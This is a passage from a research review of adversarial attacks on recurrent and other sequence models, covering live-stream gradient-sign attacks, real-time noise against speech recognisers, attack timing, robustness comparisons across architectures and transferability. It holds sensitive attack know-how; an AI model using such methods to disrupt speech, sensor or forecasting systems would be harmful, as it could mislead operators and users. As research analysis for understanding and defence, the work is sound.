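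## Can the attack work without knowing future inputs?

An attacker who has a recording can compute the gradient over the whole sequence before changing any of it. In a live stream, such as speech or sensor readings, the attacker must perturb each value before later ones exist and cannot go back to change earlier ones. Gradient-sign attacks can still work, but the attacker needs a substitute for the part of the gradient that depends on future inputs.

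### Why the standard attack needs the whole sequence

FGSM computes gradients backward from the loss. If a network gives one answer at the end of a sequence, the attacker can't compute the loss until the last input has arrived. The gradient for an earlier input also includes the state Jacobian of every later step, which depends on that step's input. FGSM therefore suits recordings, which an attacker can alter and then submit whole.

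Not knowing future inputs weakens the attack only if those inputs would change the signs of the gradient. In the earlier network with a single state value, they never do, because the signs depend only on the recurrent weight and the number of steps left. If the weight is negative, the attacker still needs to know when the sequence will end.

Networks with gates are less predictable because they multiply values together. Suppose a network's score is x₁ × x₂. The gradient with respect to x₁ is then x₂, so an attacker who wants to lower the score should lower x₁ if x₂ is positive and raise it if x₂ is negative. At step 1, the attacker hasn't seen x₂ yet and has to guess its sign.

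### Perturbing each step as it arrives

Deka and colleagues, whose growth bound appeared in the previous section, avoid the problem by giving the attacker a goal for the present. They choose a function V of the hidden state that measures how far the network is from the correct class, and at each step they push V up as fast as the budget allows:

d_t = α · sign( (∇_h V)ᵀ · ∂f/∂x )

Here α is the per-step budget. The first factor measures how V changes with the hidden state, and the second measures how the current input changes the next hidden state. The attacker needs only the current input and the hidden state that the attacked network has already reached. Earlier perturbations have shaped that state, so each new perturbation takes their effects into account. Ordinary FGSM lacks this feedback because it computes all its perturbations from the clean sequence.

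In their first example, V is the squared shortfall of the network's confidence in the correct class below 0.9. (The formula as printed subtracts in the wrong order, which would make V grow as the network became more confident in the correct class.)

In the network with one state value, the causal attack can need a larger budget than FGSM. Let V be −h, which rises as the state moves away from "positive". Lowering the current input always lowers the current state, so the causal attack lowers every input. FGSM does the same when the recurrent weight is 0.5. When the weight is −0.5, lowering the second input raises the final score, but the causal attack still lowers that input. FGSM can then flip the answer with a budget of about 0.29, while the causal attack needs about 0.61.

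Deka and colleagues also propose two variants meant to drive the attacked state away from the clean one. The basic attack uses the network's sensitivity at the clean input, which is accurate only for small perturbations. The fixed-point variant uses the average sensitivity between the clean input and the perturbed one. That average depends on the perturbation, so the attacker recomputes both until they agree. The dynamic variant saves time by updating the previous step's perturbation instead of solving for a new one from scratch, and ran more than four times as fast in their implementation. For small perturbations, all three push in the same direction. The basic attack is the fastest because it needs only one Jacobian per step.

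To see how much planning could improve the attack, the researchers compared the basic attack with optimal control, which uses the complete signal to choose all the perturbations together. The target was a small GRU that classifies sine waves by their period. On the one signal shown, with a limit of 0.15, the two perturbations changed sign at about the same times, and both made the network choose the wrong class with more than 94% confidence. The sign attack was greedier, as expected. However, the optimal method also had to keep its perturbation small, while the sign attack used the full limit throughout, so the example doesn't show that planning has no benefit.

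### Experiments with the causal attack

The largest test used a plain recurrent network that reads MNIST digits one row at a time, so each image is a sequence of 28 steps with 28 pixels in each. Accuracy on 10,000 test images fell as the limit on each pixel rose:

| Limit per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The task may favour a causal attack, because the attacker sees 28 pixels at once and their small effects can add up within a single step.

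For human activity recognition, Deka and colleagues attacked a GRU that reads nine channels of motion-sensor data and was 93.41% accurate. They used the fixed-point variant with an L-infinity limit of 0.15, on 300 randomly sampled signals, and counted only those that the network had classified correctly. These are the shares that the attack moved to any wrong class:

| Activity | Untargeted success |
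|---|---|
| Sitting | 100% |
| Standing | 100% |
| Walking | 88.71% |
| Walking downstairs | 86.11% |
| Walking upstairs | 84.61% |
| Lying down | 20.97% |

The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on the pair of classes. The attack changed the network's prediction from standing to sitting in every case and from sitting to standing in 97.73% of cases, but almost never changed it to lying down. Sitting and standing produce similar signals, and the network confused them fairly often even without an attack.

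They also adapted the method to film reviews, using an LSTM that was 82.7% accurate. The attack passes through the review once and chooses each replacement from 20 words that the language model GPT-2 predicts are likely to follow the previous four. In one of their two examples, "really bad" became "really fantastic", which changes the meaning as well as the label.

These results show that an attack can succeed without future inputs. Deka and colleagues did not run full-sequence FGSM on the same three networks, so the results don't show how much less effective the attack is without those inputs.

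### What foresight is worth

The most direct measurement comes from Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*. Their victims, mostly LSTMs, give an output at every step, for example a hospital patient's risk of death each hour. The attacker wants the outputs to follow a chosen sequence of wrong answers. At time t, the best perturbation minimises

(loss at step t) + (losses at steps t + 1, t + 2, …),

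where each loss measures the distance from the attacker's target. The attacker can compute the first term but not the second, which depends on inputs that have not arrived. Joe and colleagues compared four ways of handling the second term. All four used repeated gradient-sign steps under the same per-step L-infinity limit.

| Attack | Future inputs it uses | Approximate success, relative to the last row |
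|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None; it ignores future losses | 71% |
| IID | Random examples from past data | 91% |
| Predictive | Forecasts by a second network | 98% |
| Clairvoyant | The real ones | 100% |

Success means the share of time steps at which the network gave the target label. Joe and colleagues report that the predictive attack was 98% as successful as the clairvoyant attack and 138% as successful as the greedy attack, and that the IID attack was 93% as successful as the predictive attack. The other figures in the table are calculated from these averages, so they are rough.

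Most of the greedy attack's loss therefore comes from not planning ahead, and much less comes from not knowing future inputs. An attacker can still learn how the network's memory will carry a perturbation forward by feeding it random data, because this depends largely on the weights. In the network with a recurrent weight of −0.5, for instance, any made-up sequence of future inputs gives the correct signs if it has the right length.

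These averages come from the largest budget tested on each dataset, where all the attacks are strong and the differences between them may be smaller than at tighter budgets. Forecasting further ahead helped only up to a point, after which errors in the forecast led the attacker to plan for inputs that never came.

The greedy attack resembles the basic attack of Deka and colleagues because both consider only the present. The gap of about 29% is therefore the best available estimate of how much their method loses by doing this, although the two studies used different networks and goals.

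### When the attacker also needs time to compute

So far, the attacker could read a value and alter it before the network received it. That is plausible for someone who controls the connection between a sensor and a computer. But someone who plays noise into a room can't intercept the sound, and must choose the noise before hearing the speech it will mix with.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this problem in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*. The longer an attacker waits, the more of the signal they know, but the less of it they can still perturb. The paper's solution is to imitate an attacker who knows the whole signal. The researchers ran a slow search on complete one-second recordings of spoken commands to find the best times for five noise bursts, each lasting 0.01 seconds. They then trained a network containing LSTM layers to predict those times from the part of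 the recording available so far. The attacker plays a burst immediately if its predicted time has arrived or passed.

The attacked model was a convolutional network that recognises ten command words. At the highest noise level, the live attack changed the network's answer for 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the search on complete recordings. At most noise levels, the live attack's success rate was 30% to 50% of the search's.

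Not knowing future input explains little of that gap. The live attacker's bursts missed the search's chosen times by an average of 0.1135 seconds. When the network was given the entire recording before predicting, it still missed them by 0.1091 seconds. The search is random and can give different times for the same recording, which makes it hard to imitate. The experiment therefore measures how well the network imitates the search more than how much knowing future input helps.

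Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, come closer to measuring how much delay weakens an attack. They wanted to protect conversations from automatic eavesdropping by playing quiet noise that disrupts DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser. Their generator uses the last two seconds of speech to produce half a second of noise to play shortly afterwards. They trained it to make noise that works against whatever the speaker is likely to say next, without trying to predict the words.

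They limited the noise to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude and measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number actually spoken:

| Noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 12.8% |
| PGD computed on past speech, played later | 20.5% |
| Trained generator | 80.2% |
| PGD computed on the complete recording | 100.9% |

PGD with the complete recording added about 90 percentage points to the error rate, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The same method applied to past speech added only 9 points, because a perturbation that fits one sound is mostly useless against the next. Even this result overstates how well PGD would work in real time, because PGD needed more than three seconds to process two seconds of speech and the test did not account for the delay. The trained generator added 69 points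 and took 0.014 seconds.

The generator adapts its noise to the speaker. When Chiquier and colleagues played the noise made for one recording over a different one, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. That was still three times the normal rate, so part of the effect doesn't depend on matching the noise to the particular speech.

### Forecasting the words

In a successor, *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) add a language model. They transcribe the first few seconds of speech, use Llama 3 8B to continue the text, and give both the sound and the text to a generator that produces three seconds of noise. They attack Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser built on a Transformer instead of a recurrent network. With one second of input speech and no delay, the attack raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.63%, compared with 12.23% for their reimplementation of the generator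 from Chiquier and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra information in the text, but their own controls complicate that explanation. The table shows word error rates averaged over four lengths of initial speech, from one to four seconds:

| Delay | Sound only | Sound and forecast text | Sound and true text | PGD on the complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 27.9% | 17.9% | 14.2% |
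| 0.5 s | 17.1% | 19.2% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| 1.0 s | 14.2% | 17.0% | 18.1% | 12.8% |

For the "true text" column, they replaced the forecast with the victim's own transcript of the speech under attack. With no delay, the transcript produced a much weaker attack than the forecast did. Text evidently helped the generator, but accurate knowledge of the coming words can't be the reason.

PGD is also a poor upper bound on attack strength here. An attacker with the complete recording could always copy the live attacker's noise, so the best possible offline attack is at least as strong as any live one. PGD scored lower because it failed to find the best perturbation, so the comparison can't show that predicting future inputs makes up for not knowing them.

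The forecast's advantage also shrinks, from about 12 points without a delay to 2 to 3 points with one. The full system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce its noise, so the results with a delay are closer to what an attacker would achieve in practice. A single noise pattern used for every recording averaged 13.8% with no delay, only slightly less than the generator that takes the sound as input.

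### Choosing when to attack

Some attackers can perturb only a few inputs, perhaps because each attempt risks detection. As each input arrives, they must decide whether to attack it or wait for a better one that may never come. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot.

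Their algorithm, Virtual+, spends k attacks on a stream as follows:

1. Watch the first part of the stream without attacking. Give each item a value, the loss that an attack on it would cause, and list the k highest values.
2. After that, attack any new item whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, and put the new value in its place.
3. Stop after k attacks.

For long streams in random order, Mladenovic and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves on average at least 42.7% of the best possible total value when k is 2, 45.7% when k is 3 and 47.7% when k is 4. It did far better in practice. In one experiment, the attacker picked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from a stream and perturbed them with FGSM, estimating the values on a substitute model. The attack fooled the target on 85.2% of the chosen images, compared with 86.5% when choosing with hindsight and the target's true losses,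 and 59.2% when choosing at random.

This attacker therefore loses very little by making irrevocable choices, but the stream consisted of separate images in random order. The proof does not cover recurrent networks, where an attack on one step changes the hidden state and so the value of attacking the next step.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) test selective attacks on a convolutional network that uses real data to forecast a household's electricity use one step ahead. The attacker uses FGSM or an iterated version on fewer than 10% of the steps. The network also gives a range that should contain the true value, and the attack starts whenever this range is unusually wide. The forecast error on the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored the range and altered a similar share of steps.

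This result probably overstates the benefit of good timing. A wide range means that the forecaster is uncertain, as Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' own explanation of the method implies, although they describe it as a sign of confidence. The attack therefore picks moments when the forecast would often be poor anyway, and its error is measured only at those moments. On one dataset, tripling FGSM's ε from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error of the selective attack only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error of the other attack rose from 0.098 to 0.161. If the perturbation were causing most of the selective attack's error, the larger budget should have made more difference. They do not report the error on the same steps without an attack, which would show how much the perturbation added.

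### One perturbation across many windows

Many systems handle a stream without a recurrent network by repeatedly classifying a sliding window of recent readings. Each reading then appears in many windows. An attacker who runs FGSM on each window separately may raise a reading in one window and lower it in the next, which is impossible in a real signal.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a single perturbation that fools the classifier in many windows of readings. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles from the beam of CERN's Large Hadron Collider into an absorber. To align it, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record beam losses. A convolutional network labels each window "channeling" (the crystal is well aligned), "partial well"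 (a weaker effect at a poor angle) or "no channeling".

Consecutive windows share all but one reading, so each reading must have the same perturbation in every window that contains it. Fink and colleagues add one perturbation to the whole recording and use gradients to increase the number of misclassified windows within a chosen stretch. They limit the change in each channel to 12% of that channel's standard deviation. Most of that 12% is reserved for changes that affect both monitors together, as real beam fluctuations would.

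The attack also has to allow for preprocessing. The system rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changing one reading slightly alters all the others in the window. When Fink and colleagues ignored this and attacked the rescaled values of single windows directly, the software reported only 9.5% accuracy on the test windows. The true accuracy under that attack was 76.7%, because many of the perturbations could not occur in the real system or had no effect there.

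In the demonstration, one perturbation changed the answer from "channeling" to "partial well" across windows 190 to 205, which could make operators miss the correct angle and repeat the scan. The class probabilities changed smoothly from window to window, so the output did not look erratic. The demonstration was a single example on one recorded scan, and the attacker knew the whole scan in advance. During a live scan, an attacker could choose only the newest reading in each window, because the system would already have received the rest.

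## Are recurrent networks easier or harder to fool than convolutional ones?

Neither recurrent nor convolutional networks are consistently easier to fool when tested under the same conditions. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input and keep no memory, did somewhat worse in two of the main comparisons. But those comparisons cover few datasets, and their results depend heavily on the attack. In at least one case, an LSTM looked robust only because the gradient attack on it worked badly.

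### What counts as a fair comparison

Results from separate studies do not show whether recurrent networks are easier to fool than convolutional ones, because the studies differ in their datasets, perturbation size (ε) and measure of the attack's effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ten datasets, FGSM with an ε of 0.3 succeeded on about 72% of series against LSTMs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) reports that FGSM with an ε of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network by 43.2% on average across 85 datasets.

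A fair comparison uses the same data, scaling and attack budget for both kinds of network. It also needs an attack that works well against both, and it should report each network's accuracy before the attack.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first broad test of gradient-sign attacks on time series, but both networks they tested were convolutional, so their results don't show whether recurrent networks are easier or harder to fool. The iterated attack reduced the accuracy of one of the two networks, a ResNet with nine convolutional layers, by 56.89% on average.

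They did find that short series were harder to attack. The dataset with the shortest series, 24 values of electricity demand, was the second hardest for both attacks, and one example from it changed class under FGSM only when ε reached 0.3. They attribute this to the attacker having fewer values to change. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up over many inputs, but that argument may not apply here. The ResNet averages its features over time before classifying them, which divides the influence of each step by the length of the series, so doubling the length need not increase the total shift.

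### Forecasting power use and share prices

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, made one of the clearest matched comparisons. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU to forecast a household's electricity use from 14 hours of data, and Google's share price from 60 days of data. They attacked all three with ε = 0.2. The iterated attack took 200 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach the full budget. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the forecasts, with the increase over the error without an attack:

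| Dataset | Network | No attack | FGSM | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | Convolutional | 0.562 | 0.674 (+20%) | 0.708 (+26%) |
| Household power | LSTM | 0.541 | 0.608 (+12%) | 0.665 (+23%) |
| Household power | GRU | 0.543 | 0.603 (+11%) | 0.661 (+22%) |
| Google shares | Convolutional | 0.81 | 0.94 (+16%) | 1.10 (+35%) |
| Google shares | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.87 (+13%) | 0.98 (+27%) |
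| Google shares | GRU | 0.76 | 0.86 (+13%) | 0.98 (+29%) |

The convolutional network's error rose most in all four comparisons. It was also the least accurate network before the attack, but this doesn't explain the result, because the same increase is a smaller percentage of a larger starting error.

But the difference is modest, and on the power data it shrinks under the stronger, iterated attack. FGSM raised the convolutional network's error by 20% and the LSTM's by 12%, while the iterated attack raised them by 26% and 23%. Mode and Hoque trained each type of network only once per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could account for the gap of three percentage points under the iterated attack. The networks also had different numbers of units per layer.

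An attack can distort a single forecast more than the average errors indicate. The convolutional network's forecast of power use for one hour rose from 4.51 kilowatts without an attack to 5.24 under FGSM and 6.94 under the iterated attack.

### Seven models and an uncertain budget

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, compared more architectures. They attacked seven networks on five forecasting tasks and on one classification task, which was to tell from brain signals whether a person's eyes were open. The table shows how FGSM affected four of the networks. The first five rows give the RMSE and the last gives accuracy:

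| Task | LSTM | GRU | Plain recurrent | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.03 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.09 |
| Power use | 0.03 → 0.26 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.02 → 0.24 |
| Humidity | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Wind speed | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.09 |
| Hurricane intensity | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.39 |
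| Eye state | 82% → 59% | 81% → 59% | 75% → 65% | 77% → 66% |

Galib and Bashyal's results give little support to their conclusion that the GRU and the plain recurrent network seem more vulnerable than the other models. On three of the five forecasting tasks, both ended within 0.01 of the convolutional network. On the eye-state task, the plain recurrent network lost the least accuracy of all seven models.

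In the temperature row, FGSM multiplied the GRU's error by nine and the LSTM's by three, yet both networks ended with the same error. The GRU looks more fragile only because it was more accurate before the attack. Its initial error of 0.01 is rounded, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 19. On the eye-state task, the LSTM lost 23 percentage points of accuracy and the convolutional network lost 11. The LSTM started five points higher but finished seven points lower, so its better start cannot explain the whole difference.

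The budgets are a more serious problem. Galib and Bashyal used an ε between 0.1 and 0.3 "depending on the model", but do not list the value for each model. If the GRU had a budget of 0.3 and the LSTM 0.1, the attack could change each of the GRU's input values by up to three times as much.

The attacks also ranked in an unexpected order. On the power data, FGSM raised the LSTM's error to 0.26, PGD to 0.18 and the basic iterative method to only 0.09. An iterated attack with the same budget can reproduce FGSM by taking one full-sized step, so a well-tuned one should do at least as much damage. Galib and Bashyal suggest that the basic iterative method is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. Smaller budgets or badly chosen steps are more likely explanations.

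Finally, for four of the seven models, the temperature errors are identical to the wind speed errors, both before the attack and under all three attacks. This could be a coincidence of rounding, but one set of figures may have been copied from the other. The study is good evidence that all seven models are vulnerable, but it doesn't reliably show which is most vulnerable.

### How the choice of attack reverses the ranking

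Baronov and colleagues ran FGSM and a ten-step iterated version on an LSTM, a convolutional network (ResCNN) and a Transformer (PatchTST), using three two-class datasets from the UCR archive. They compared these attacks with GENADA, their own method, which trains a separate network to produce the perturbations. GENADA can apply its changes in one step or several, and all the attacks work under an L-infinity limit. These are the shares of test series for which the network changed its answer:

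| Dataset | Attack | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | FGSM | 36.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| PowerCons | Iterated FGSM | 11.3% | 88.7% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | Best of four attacks | 67.4% | 88.7% | 67.4% |
| GunPoint | FGSM | 53.3% | 6.4% | 87.6% |
| GunPoint | Iterated FGSM | 82.0% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GunPoint | Best of four attacks | 82.0% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Strawberry | FGSM | 82.4% | 22.7% | 62.9% |
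| Strawberry | Iterated FGSM | 87.3% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Strawberry | Best of four attacks | 87.3% | 97.3% | 95.1% |

With FGSM alone, the convolutional network looks much harder to fool than the LSTM on GunPoint and Strawberry, but the stronger, iterated attack reverses the ranking on both. On GunPoint, it raised the convolutional network's fooling rate from 6.4% to 98.9%. The gradient at the original series was evidently a poor guide to the effect of a large step, and recomputing it after each smaller step fixed the problem.

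Results from the iterated attack can also be misleading, because it can miss perturbations that would fool the network. On PowerCons, it changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's answers, fewer than FGSM did, while the multi-step version of GENADA changed 67.4%. Judged by the iterated attack alone, the LSTM would seem almost eight times as hard to fool as the convolutional network. Baronov and colleagues recognise that the attack was weak here, because the networks they trained to imitate it did poorly.

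They do not say why it failed. The signs of the gradient may have kept changing between iterations, so that small steps cancelled out, or the attack may have stopped at a point where every small step lowered the loss. A gradient that shrinks as it passes back through the hidden states does not explain the failure by itself, because the attack uses only the sign.

Under the most effective of the four attacks in each case, the convolutional network was the easiest to fool on all three datasets. The LSTM was the hardest to fool on two and tied with the Transformer on the third. The gap between the LSTM and the convolutional network was 10 to 21 percentage points, and on PowerCons it was much smaller than under the iterated attack alone. The best of four attacks gives only a minimum for how often a network can be fooled, so the true gap may be smaller still if gradient attacks generally work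 worse on LSTMs.

The way Baronov and colleagues report their results limits the comparison further. They give the budget only as a range, from 0.3 to 0.4. Their rates count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, and their main results omit accuracy before the attack.

An earlier study has the right design but does not report a usable ranking of the architectures. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network with attention, a state-space model and a Transformer on six UCR datasets. Their main results are averages over all four models. They also give scores for each model on PowerCons, but these combine how often the attack fools the classifier with how often it escapes a detector of the same architecture. A high score for the recurrent network could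 therefore mean that recurrent classifiers are easy to fool or that recurrent detectors are bad at spotting attacks.

### State-space models

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also carry a state from step to step. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, compared five of them on MNIST digits. They fed in each image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 784 steps, with ε = 0.3. The table shows accuracy without any special defence:

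| Model | No attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 99.16% | 4.57% | 0.07% |
| DSS | 99.38% | 7.34% | 0.23% |
| S5 | 98.98% | 3.66% | 0.29% |
| Mega | 99.34% | 9.54% | 0.25% |
| Mamba | 98.93% | 25.53% | 0.09% |

Under PGD, Mamba kept more than five times as much accuracy as S4. Qi and colleagues suggest that it may help that Mamba adjusts its recurrence to the input, while S4 uses the same recurrence throughout. But the stronger AutoAttack reduced both models' accuracy to almost zero, so Mamba's advantage came from the weakness of PGD. On CIFAR-10, S4 did better than Mamba even under PGD, with 10.38% accuracy against 5.76%.

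Adversarial training produced a more extreme case. After training on attacked digits, S4 scored 99.92% under ten-step PGD but 0.26% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean digits fell to 53.26%. Scoring far higher under PGD than on clean digits is reason to doubt the PGD result, even without a second attack.

Qi and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, but their CIFAR-10 results can be compared with those of Mądry and colleagues, who trained a convolutional network with an almost identical budget. The adversarially trained S4 classified 64.67% of clean images correctly and 36.19% after ten steps of PGD, both well below the convolutional network's figures. But S4 kept 56% of its clean accuracy, while the convolutional network kept 57% after seven steps and 52% after twenty. Most of the gap in accuracy existed before any attack, perhaps because images are hard to recognise when read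 pixel by pixel. The two networks also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of recurrence.

The financial test mentioned earlier, in which FGSM hurt Mamba more than a Transformer, did not include a convolutional network either.

### Recurrence over time and over refinement passes

A network can also use recurrence to process the same input repeatedly, whereas an LSTM receives a new input at every step. RAFT, a network that estimates motion, compares two video frames, estimates how far each point has moved, and then improves that estimate in repeated refinement passes through the same recurrent unit. It carries nothing over from one pair of frames to the next.

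Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested both kinds of recurrence. The task was to judge from a video whether an approaching object would hit the observer. Three of the networks are recurrent over time:

- FlyNet follows the measured wiring of a fruit fly's visual system.
- CTRNN has the same dynamics but denser connections, which it learned in training.
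- sCTRNN is a pruned version of CTRNN with as many connections as FlyNet.

The attacker changes the pattern on the object's surface, which then moves with the object through all the frames. The scores below show accuracy under 100-step PGD, averaged over a range of budgets, where 1 means no errors:

| Network | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| CTRNN | 0.537 | 0.658 |
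| sCTRNN | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Convolutional, 2 frames | 0.385 | 0.592 |
| Convolutional, 5 frames | 0.320 | 0.584 |
| Convolutional, 10 frames | 0.448 | 0.605 |
| RAFT, 1 pass | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| RAFT, 6 passes | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| RAFT, 12 passes | 0.766 | 0.793 |

CTRNN and sCTRNN were more robust than all the convolutional networks, but FlyNet was not, so recurrence over time did not guarantee an advantage. The three recurrent networks differed more from one another than the convolutional ones did, so the pattern of connections seems to matter at least as much as the presence of memory. Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each architecture. The networks also range in size from 734 adjustable parameters in FlyNet to about 414,000 in the convolutional networks and 1.5 million in sCTRNN.

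More refinement passes made RAFT more robust to white-box attacks, with most of the gain between 6 and 12 passes. They did not help a version of RAFT given the coarser, fly-like input that FlyNet receives. That version scored 0.531, 0.516 and 0.524 under the L2 budget with 1, 6 and 12 passes.

The extra passes also did not help against black-box attacks, possibly because a white-box attacker has to compute gradients back through every pass. If those gradients become less useful as the passes add up, the attack gets weaker even though the network is no more robust. The passes may also have made the network more robust in a way that the black-box attacks were too weak to reveal. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Garcia-Duran and colleagues warn that the RAFT result does not carry over directly to FlyNet, which updates its state only once per frame.

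Memory helped more clearly against ordinary disturbances. All three networks with recurrence over time scored at least 0.87 on average across noise, flicker, camera shake and fog. Their states change gradually, which smooths out disturbances that differ from frame to frame but does not remove an adversarial pattern that stays on the object throughout the video. FlyNet scored 0.989 with random noise on the object's surface and 0.379 under the L2 attack.

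They also found that the adversarial patterns fooled FlyNet by reversing the correlation it uses to detect motion. The network compares a slightly delayed signal from one point with the current signal from its neighbour. When a bright object approaches, its edge moves outward, so an inner point brightens first and an outer point brightens a moment later. The delayed inner signal then matches the current outer one, which indicates approach. If the outer point darkens instead, the match becomes a mismatch, and the same calculation indicates that the object is receding.

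The researchers then designed patterns to reverse the correlation without using the network. These lowered FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3, while patterns that strengthened the correlation kept it above 0.8. So the weakness is in how the network compares different moments, which a classifier of single images doesn't do. A convolutional network that takes several frames as input also has to compare moments and might share the weakness, but the researchers ran this test only on FlyNet.

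### Memory in agents

In theory, too, memory should help an agent that acts in the world. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers attackers who alter what an agent observes but not the world itself. An agent that reacts only to its current observation cannot check whether it is false. Remembering earlier observations and actions lets an agent work out where it is likely to be, and so rely less on a false reading.

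They illustrate this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. The attacker can make the agent believe it is one square away from its true position. A policy that uses only the current observation, and is optimal without an attack, repeatedly runs into traps. The agent uses an exact table of actions, so the failure doesn't come from a flaw in a neural network. They also computed a policy that is robust to the same attacker, and it relies on the history of observations.

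Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that LSTM policies could be more robust than feed-forward ones in four simulated control tasks. They trained these policies against an attacker that learned alongside the agent, so the result shows that memory can help an agent trained under attack, but it doesn't show that an ordinary LSTM is safer. The attacker also learned by trial and error instead of following the policy's gradient, and the feed-forward policies were not convolutional, so the experiment bears only indirectly on how recurrent and convolutional networks compare under gradient-sign attacks.

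## Do perturbations made for one recurrent model fool another?

An attacker without a model's weights can compute a perturbation on a substitute model, but this works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. Most of the evidence on recurrent networks comes from speech recognition. There, perturbations that only have to cause errors often transfer at least partly, but those that have to produce an exact sentence rarely transfer between recurrent models.

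### What transfer requires

Let gᴬ be the input gradient of the substitute and gᴮ that of the target. FGSM on the substitute changes input i by ε × sign(gᵢᴬ), so the target's loss changes by roughly

ε × Σ sign(gᵢᴬ) × gᵢᴮ.

The perturbation raises the target model's loss at inputs where the two models' gradients have the same sign, and lowers it at the rest. If all the target's gradients are the same size and the signs match on a share p of the inputs, the transferred attack raises the loss by 2p − 1 times as much as a direct attack would. With 60% agreement, that is 20% as much. On a recording with 96,000 values, random signs would typically achieve only about 0.3%, so even modest agreement gives the attacker a large advantage over noise.

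Networks that differ in memory can have different gradient signs for the same input. In the earlier three-step example, the perturbation made for a recurrent weight of 0.5 moves the second input the wrong way for a network with a weight of −0.5, so it does only 44% as much damage to that network as the network's own best perturbation.

Perturbations made for one image classifier often transfer to another. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits, all with the same set-up, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). The iterated gradient-sign attack transferred in 100% of cases, even though they counted a success only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label.

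### Exact phrases and DeepSpeech

The same standard gave the opposite result for speech. In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained copies of the recurrent recogniser DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and perturbed them until one copy output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". Carlini and Wagner's audio attack produced 17,243 successful recordings, and PGD produced nearly 240,000 more. None made another copy output the chosen phrase.

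Perturbations transferred no better between copies trained with the same random seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random variations in GPU calculations during training, which give even these copies different decision boundaries.

The 17,243 recordings come from at most 1,078 combinations of a recording and a phrase, because the researchers saved several versions of many attacks. The totals therefore overstate the amount of evidence. Still, the result for exact phrases is clear, since none of the recordings made another copy output the chosen phrase. The other copies may have transcribed the speech incorrectly, because any output other than the chosen phrase counted as a failed attack.

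Some perturbations transferred when the attacker aimed for a smaller change in the transcription. In one test, the target was the model's second most likely transcription, which might differ from the correct one by a word or two. Quiet perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. When the target was the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

### Is recurrence the obstacle?

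In their 2022 study, Abdullah and colleagues tried to find out why speech attacks transfer so badly. They first changed parts of DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% with every change. They then built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for one-second recordings of the words "one" to "nine". It computes standard acoustic features (MFCCs) for each short frame of sound, passes them through a plain recurrent layer, and outputs one character per frame.

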